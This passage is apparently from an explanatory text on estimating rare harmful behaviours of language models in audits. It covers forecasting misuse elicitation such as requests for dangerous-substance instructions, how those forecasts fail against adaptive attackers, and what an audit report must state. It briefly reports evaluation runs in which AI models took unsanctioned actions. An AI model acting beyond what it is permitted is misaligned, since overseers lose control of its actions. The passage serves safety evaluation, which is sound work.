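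Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined chance of one in a million. At each step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth than QLD's but more scattered. It generally did better than QLD when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, and QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. An auditor therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

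These experiments all concern single tokens and artificial inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used more realistic requests, including attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances. They gave each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They converted p to the score −ln(−ln p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each was, and extended the line.

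On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 4.1, so the forecast probability for the worst query in 100,000 is 1.7%.

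Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with the results of up to 90,000 queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all their settings for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

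Most of this work measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores other wordings of that answer. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but sampling 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries means generating a million answers. The steered sampling described above could reduce that number.

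Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a case where the forecast for the highest-risk prompts was too low for all eleven models they tested. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

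They separate the error into three parts:

- Random variation in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high.
- Curvature, when the highest scores do not follow a straight line. This can push the forecast in either direction.
- A rare kind of input that is missing from the test set, which makes the forecast too low.

The highest scores in a small audit reveal little about whether the curve bends beyond them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a standard way to classify the upper end of a set of scores as heavy, exponential or bounded, but, as its title indicates, such estimates are fragile. A curve fitted to common inputs also cannot reveal a rare kind of input that behaves differently. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and say that people who adapt their attacks to the model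 could break that assumption.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. An auditor of a finished model cannot use this remedy, and a developer who does would still need to show that the forecast works on fresh inputs.

### What the report must state

Another person should be able to recalculate the audit's claim from the report alone. For that, the report has to give:

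- The requirement, the rule for deciding whether an item passed, and the judge's measured error rates.
- The exact version of the model, its settings, its tools and any filters the auditor switched off.
- The list or source of the items and the probability of choosing each one, with random checks separate from directed ones.
- The planned number of checks, the actual number, the stopping rule, and every earlier attempt or abandoned run.
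- The result of each check, along with its model, scenario, template and date, so that a reader can group related checks.
- Any result that the auditor inferred without checking it, the ranking or other assumption behind the inference, and the spot checks that tested it.
- The formula and confidence level behind each limit, and for a forecast, the scores and how far the auditor extended them.

Readers can work out from AISI's page that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs included unsanctioned actions. To allow for clustering, they would also need each run's range, prompt and start time.

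After the clean audit of the 1,024 items, the auditor can report that they drew 264 items at random, checked each once on a named version of the model, stopped as planned and found no failures. They can also claim, with 95% confidence, that at most nine of the 1,024 items fail on that version.
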